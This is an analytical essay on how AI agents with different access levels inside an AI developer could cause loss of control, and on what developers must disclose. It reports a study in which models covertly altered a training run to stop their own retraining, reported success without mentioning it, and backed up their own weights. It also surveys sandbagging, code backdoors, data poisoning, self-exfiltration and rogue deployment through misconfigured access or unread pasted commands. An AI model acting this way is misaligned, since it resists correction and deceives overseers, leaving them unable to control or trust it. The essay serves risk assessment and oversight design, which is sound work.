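Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a developer as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. An escape could lead to that state, but so could a long series of small, unnoticed changes to shared code.

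### Four access profiles

The four profiles below give the same model very different levels of access, ordered from narrowest to widest, to show more clearly how much each pathway depends on permissions.

- Text only. The model receives text and returns text to a person. No scaffold carries out its requests.
- Sealed sandbox. The agent writes and runs code in a closed environment with no network connection, no credentials and no link to other machines. A person or an automatic process collects its work.
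- Employee access. The agent works under an engineer's account. It reads internal documents, edits shared code, adds to datasets and starts ordinary jobs. It reaches every model, including the one that drives it, through an interface that returns only text or scores.
- Cluster access. The agent can also load and read weights, and it administers the cluster, including other people's jobs and the accounts those jobs run under.

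Real agents often fall between these profiles. Mythos Preview, which occasionally had sensitive access but could not manage access controls, probably fell between the last two.

### Which pathways does each profile leave open?

An agent can usually follow a pathway by more than one route. Let *C* be the set of things that one route requires, *E* the agent's effective access, and *F* whatever else the agent could gain by exploiting security flaws within its ability. Each route then gets one of three verdicts:

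$$\begin{aligned} \text{open:} \quad & C \subseteq E \\ \text{needs a flaw:} \quad & C \not\subseteq E \ \text{ but } \ C \subseteq E \cup F \\ \text{ruled out:} \quad & C \not\subseteq E \cup F \end{aligned}$$

A pathway is open if any of its routes is open. Permissions rule it out only if they rule out every route.

The verdicts in the next table are inferences from what each pathway requires, not findings by Anthropic or any other developer. They assume that the agent's work includes safety research, coding and data generation.

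| Pathway | Text only | Sealed sandbox | Employee access | Cluster access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance | Open: poor advice needs no tools | Open: it can also run weak experiments | Open: more of the research depends on it | Open: it can also waste large runs |
| Targeted undermining | Open: one wrong answer may be enough if people trust it | Open for its own experiments; reaching other people's needs a flaw | Open: it can edit code and inputs that other experiments use | Open: it can change any run |
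| Code backdoors | Open if people use its code | Open if its code leaves the sandbox | Open: it proposes changes to shared code, subject to review | Open: it can also change systems that code review does not cover |
| Poisoned training data | Open if its text becomes training data | Open if its datasets leave the sandbox | Open: it can add to datasets | Open: it can also change stored datasets |
| Self-exfiltration | Ruled out: it cannot open a file or a connection | Needs flaws in both the sandbox and the protection of the weights | Needs a flaw: the interface does not give out weights | Open if its machines can send data out, though egress limits slow the copying |
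| Rogue internal deployment | Ruled out: it cannot start a program | Needs a flaw: the sandbox has no link to weights or a model server | Open if it can use an identity exempt from the checks; otherwise needs a flaw | Open: it has weights, chips and control of jobs |

Only two of the 24 verdicts are "ruled out", and both concern a model that can only write. The verdicts change a great deal from left to right in the last two rows, but hardly at all in the first four.

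Narrow permissions restrict escapes and internal copies most, because both need things that a company can often withhold without disrupting ordinary work, such as weight files, a way to send out terabytes of data, or an identity that nobody monitors. In the first four pathways, the agent does its assigned work badly or dishonestly. An agent that writes training data, for example, can write bad training data with the same permissions. To rule that out, the company would have to stop training on the agent's text, which means withdrawing the assignment.

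Narrow permissions reduce the scale of harm even in scenarios that remain plausible, and a plausible scenario may still be unlikely. If a text-only model writes a backdoor, a person has to copy it into the codebase, and whoever reviews the change may notice it. A model that underperforms on safety research has to do so very often to have much effect. Anthropic expected that underperformance by Mythos Preview would be unlikely to make staff take more than four times as long to carry out a specific experiment correctly, if the project was at least one employee's main priority.

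That estimate relied on people checking the model's work, not on limits to its access. In April, people reviewed the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some of the research code. A flaw in an early safety experiment could therefore be reviewed by fewer people than a flaw in the software that runs the cluster. Automatic filters covered much but not all of the training data, and staff also looked at samples.

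The rows also affect each other. An agent that leaves a backdoor in a sandbox's software could give a later agent the security flaw it needs to escape. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the company's own sandboxes. Partly for that reason, Anthropic thought the model would be somewhat likely to fail if it tried to break out, provided it had not consistently held back during the search. Whether escape is plausible for a sandboxed agent can therefore depend on whether a model did honest security research earlier, which permissions cannot guarantee.

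### Sabotage within granted access

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation close to the employee profile, in a simulated company that was an AI developer. The work came out of an Anthropic research fellowship.

In the scenario, a team removes chosen concepts from a model during training. It has already removed violence and deception, and now plans to remove introspection, the model's representation of its own inner states. The agent under test, the project's main research agent, learns from old messages that it objected to the plan, that the project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post, and that the training run will start at ten that night.

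In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the approved values for the run with zeros, so the run finished normally without removing the concept. It could do this because it had write access to a folder that the job read from, and the job did not check the values against the approved ones. The agent reported success without mentioning the replacement, then admitted it when the project lead asked direct questions before releasing the model.

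The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models from six developers. An automated auditor simulated the company, and GPT-5.5, itself one of the 12 models, sorted the transcripts. In a covert intervention, the model secretly changed the run and presented it as legitimate. In a disclosed intervention, it blocked or changed the run without authorisation but told the team.

| Model | Covert, of 20 runs | Disclosed, of 20 runs |
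|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

Together, the models intervened without authorisation in 100 of the 240 runs and told the team in 88 of those. Disclosure matters because a team that knows about a change can reverse it. Kimi K2.6's one covert case was an unauthorised backup of a checkpoint, in effect an extra copy of the simulated model's weights.

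These figures are poor estimates of how often agents would do this at a real company. Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that produced failures and refined it mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against ranking models by the results. The samples are also small. By the method they use for their error bars, 11 covert cases in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and no cases in 20 runs are consistent with a rate of up to about 16%.

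Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged seven of those 12 runs and four of the other eight, too small a difference to show that suspecting a test caused the sabotage. Every run used the same scenario, so the rates also cannot show whether losing the permission to post made sabotage more likely.

The experiment is much better evidence about what such sabotage requires. In the clearest case, the agent did not have to steal a credential, copy the model that drove it or leave the company's network. It had permission to write to the folder, although the team had not authorised the change. A company that checked the agent's actions against its permissions would have found nothing wrong.

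The replacement would have failed if the agent had been unable to write to that folder, or if the job had accepted only the approved values. But in other runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro edited settings or production code instead. Without permission to change the folder, the settings or the production code, the agent could have done little of the work this team had given it.

In another case study from the same work, models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Labelling a transcript only requires writing text, so even the narrowest profile allows it. If a developer trains or tests a later model on such labels, a false label could do damage that limits on network access or credentials would not prevent.

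### What does "ruled out" assume?

If permissions rule out a pathway, the agent cannot follow it even if it wants to. This conclusion rests on three assumptions. The first is that the systems enforce the permissions as the company wrote them. The second is that someone has traced the agent's effective access, including chains through other accounts and through people. The third is that the agent cannot find and exploit a flaw to gain the access it lacks. A "needs a flaw" verdict also depends on the first two assumptions.

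The easiest assumption to get wrong is how the system is configured. Suppose the sandboxed agent's environment runs, by mistake, under a general cluster account that can start jobs with model weights. The agent could then start a rogue internal deployment, even though on paper it has no credentials and no link to other machines. The verdict for that scenario would change from "needs a flaw" to "open". Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had a similar mismatch, in which machines that were supposed to be offline had an internet connection.

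A model's effective access can change which scenarios are plausible even when every permission is set correctly. Suppose a text-only model suggests commands to a hurried engineer, who pastes each one into her terminal without reading it. She is executing the model's output as a scaffold would, so the model can act with her permissions. If she would start a program she hasn't examined, a rogue internal deployment is no longer ruled out. *The Loss of Control Playbook* advises decision-makers to consider that more capable systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. The model in this example doesn't need to manipulate the engineer, because she already runs its commands without checking them.

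The assumption about flaws can fail even if the permissions stay the same. If a company replaces the model in a sandbox with a much stronger one, *E* stays the same but *F* may grow, because the new model can exploit weaknesses the old one could not find. Carlucci and colleagues list a mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's real capabilities or autonomy as one of the hazards. A verdict therefore applies to a particular model as well as to a set of permissions.

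This limits one advantage that Apollo Research claims for its approach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends working on permissions and affordances partly because researchers disagree about which capabilities could cause loss of control, and at what level. Permissions alone are enough to show that a pathway is open, but ruling one out also requires judging what the model could do with a flaw, so the disagreement about capabilities still matters.

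If one in 10,000 of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents ran with a wrong setting, three agents at any one time would have access that their profile did not describe. A test of one sandbox would almost certainly miss them. The company would have to check every agent's settings automatically, and separately test whether a capable model can get past correct settings.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) treat such claims as arguments from "opportunity". They sort safety arguments by whether the model has the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause harm. They consider arguments from opportunity strongest when testers regularly try to defeat the controls. Testers should give the model the same access it has in actual use, because a test with less access could miss a way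 around the controls. Even then, the model's failure to defeat the controls is imperfect evidence, since it might be holding back.

The guide also predicts that motive will matter most in the long run, as models gain both the ability and the opportunity to do harm. This is already largely the case for the four pathways that run through assigned work, because the assignment itself gives the model the opportunity. A developer therefore has to rely on the model's inclinations, checks of its work, and whatever limits remain in its abilities.

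### What would let someone check a verdict?

A checkable threat model starts with a record of the access an agent has before anything goes wrong. A reviewer cannot test the statement "our agents have limited access" because it does not specify the access. The table gives an invented record for the agent that repairs the nightly job and explains why a reviewer would need each entry.

| Entry | Nightly-job agent | Reason to record it |
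|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own, acting for one engineer; the job has a separate account | The job's account may have permissions that the agent lacks |
| Resources | Reads and edits one code folder; reruns one job | Other programs may run whatever the agent can change |
| Weight level | Starts a job that loads one test model; cannot open the files itself | A hidden copy of a strong model could do more than a copy of a weak one |
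| Compute | Eight GPUs | Limits the size and speed of a complete instance |
| Network reach | The service that stores the test questions | Determines where data or requests could go |
| Duration | Two hours, or until the job succeeds | Limits how long a mistake or attack can continue |
| Delegation | May not start sub-agents | Sub-agents could multiply the access or lose the checks |
| Approvals | A person reviews every edit before the job runs | Without the review, the agent controls the job's account |
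| Exceptions | The job does not use the monitored inference server | The server's checks do not cover a model that the job loads |

These entries show that the review of each edit is the main barrier to a rogue internal deployment. If the company drops that review to save time, a hidden copy of the agent could run on eight GPUs for up to two hours. A persistent copy would still need a way to keep running after the job's time runs out.

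In this example, the exception and the approval determine whether the scenario remains plausible, but they are easy to leave out of the record because neither is a permission. The record also needs a date, the name of the model and an owner who updates it. Otherwise, a reviewer may be checking the access the agent had three months ago.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from Apollo Research, covers many of the same entries under other names. It divides an AI system's circumstances into deployment context, affordances and permissions. For example, an agent may be able to open a social media site without permission to post there, or may have permission to post but no connection to the site. In the nightly-job record, compute and network reach are mostly affordances, while identity and approvals determine permissions. The deployment context is AI research, which the *Playbook* classifies as high-stakes.

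The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists criticality, the importance of the systems an AI system interacts with, among the factors that affect risk. Permission to restart one test and permission to restart a safety check for the whole company may look identical on an access list. An access record should therefore name each resource and describe what depends on it.

Stix and colleagues divide an internal system's permissions into access, write and execute, though they acknowledge that the division is imprecise. Their "write" category includes making new affordances, such as code that later systems will use. This is a useful addition to an ordinary list of files because it covers what an agent can create.

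The *Playbook* applies least privilege to affordances as well as permissions, and advises reassessing both at set intervals or when the risk changes. Its questions address each affordance or permission separately, so they can miss dangerous chains of them. Its advice on deployment context partly makes up for this by covering failures that spread between connected systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that when a system can invoke other AI systems, change code they depend on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk.

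Kwon and Casper also note that internal users may be able to change a system's standing instructions, behavioural guidelines or connections to tools. An agent that can change these settings for other agents can alter how they behave without sharing any of their permissions. The resources entry should include these settings, which a list of files and servers could miss.

Apollo Research expects economic and strategic pressure to widen AI systems' access until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has or could get everything it needs to cause loss of control. A malfunction, whether misaligned goals or an ordinary fault, would then be enough to trigger it. The *Playbook* concludes that loss of control would probably follow eventually, because nobody could guarantee that a malfunction would never occur.

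That conclusion needs more than a risk above zero. If *h*<sub>t</sub> is the chance of loss of control in year *t*, given that it has not happened before, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-h_t)$$

If the risk of losing control stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it falls to about 37% after 100 years and keeps falling towards zero. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, that chance never drops below about 98%. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than access and capabilities grow. The *Playbook* gives reasons to doubt that they will, but it does not show that they can't.

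Threat models also differ in the size of the harm. The *Playbook* uses "deviation" for small, easily contained harm, "bounded" loss of control for severe harm that people can eventually contain, and "strict" loss of control for permanent harm on the scale of human extinction. The bounded category starts at a loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure based on a US threshold for national-level events. Pistillo and colleagues later counted the incidents of 2026 as the first real cases of bounded loss of control and noted that all of them began in internal deployment. Their wording covers events that could significantly affect homeland security, a criterion that is easier to meet than a measured loss of $1.4 billion.

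### What must developers disclose?

Kwon and Casper observe that outsiders can also learn about a public product from users, independent researchers and the press. Whether outsiders can check a claim about an internal system's access depends on what developers disclose and to whom.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have substantially identical text on the internal use of AI models, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both require large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must review whether their safeguards are adequate when they decide to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

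Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. A developer has to describe its practices and then follow its own plan. It could apparently comply without disclosing which identities its agents use or how many of them can start jobs that load weights. A regulator could learn from such a report that the company has considered the risk, but could not use it to reproduce any of the verdicts in the profile table.

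The European Union's Code of Practice is more specific, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The underlying AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks from the development and use of the most powerful general-purpose models, but does not state explicitly whether internal use counts. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how a model has been used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and describe all their security measures. They must also protect against insider threats, including self-exfiltration and sabotage by models.

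These duties cover parts of the nightly-job record. A description of a model's use would show that it repairs tests of other models, and a description of security measures might mention the review of its edits. The verdict depends on how the agent's account, the job's account and the unmonitored server are connected, and neither duty clearly requires the developer to show that.

Companies must also report some incidents. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on severity. These reports may reveal that an assumption about access was false, but only after that assumption has failed.

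Delaney and colleagues recommend more than any of the three frameworks requires. They want developers to report whether models can run commands or change code, with what privileges and limits, how much of their code reaches production without human review, and whether they can widen their own access. Developers should also explain why they left out any type of evidence. Most of this would fit in a public summary, although the guide reserves details about human insiders for a confidential annex.

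Under the guide, a minor change, such as giving a model one new tool, does not by itself call for a new report. This keeps the paperwork manageable, and the guide says that small changes can add up. But one new tool can connect a sandbox to an account that loads weights, and so change a scenario's verdict from "needs a flaw" to "open". A developer could update its own record whenever access changes and send a new report only if a verdict changes. Under the guide's proposed schedule, a regulator would receive that report within 14 days if the change undermined the company's earlier safety argument.

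Someone inside the company has to be responsible for that comparison. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents do not identify who carries out the catastrophic risk assessments or prepares the quarterly summaries, although both correspond to legal duties. A regulator could ask the company who does this work.

A detailed record would also help an agent looking for a way around its limits, because it would list every exception in one place. Delaney and colleagues advise developers to consider misbehaving AI systems as possible readers when deciding what to remove from public summaries. The same caution applies internally, where an agent with employee access may be able to read the full record unless the company restricts who can open it.
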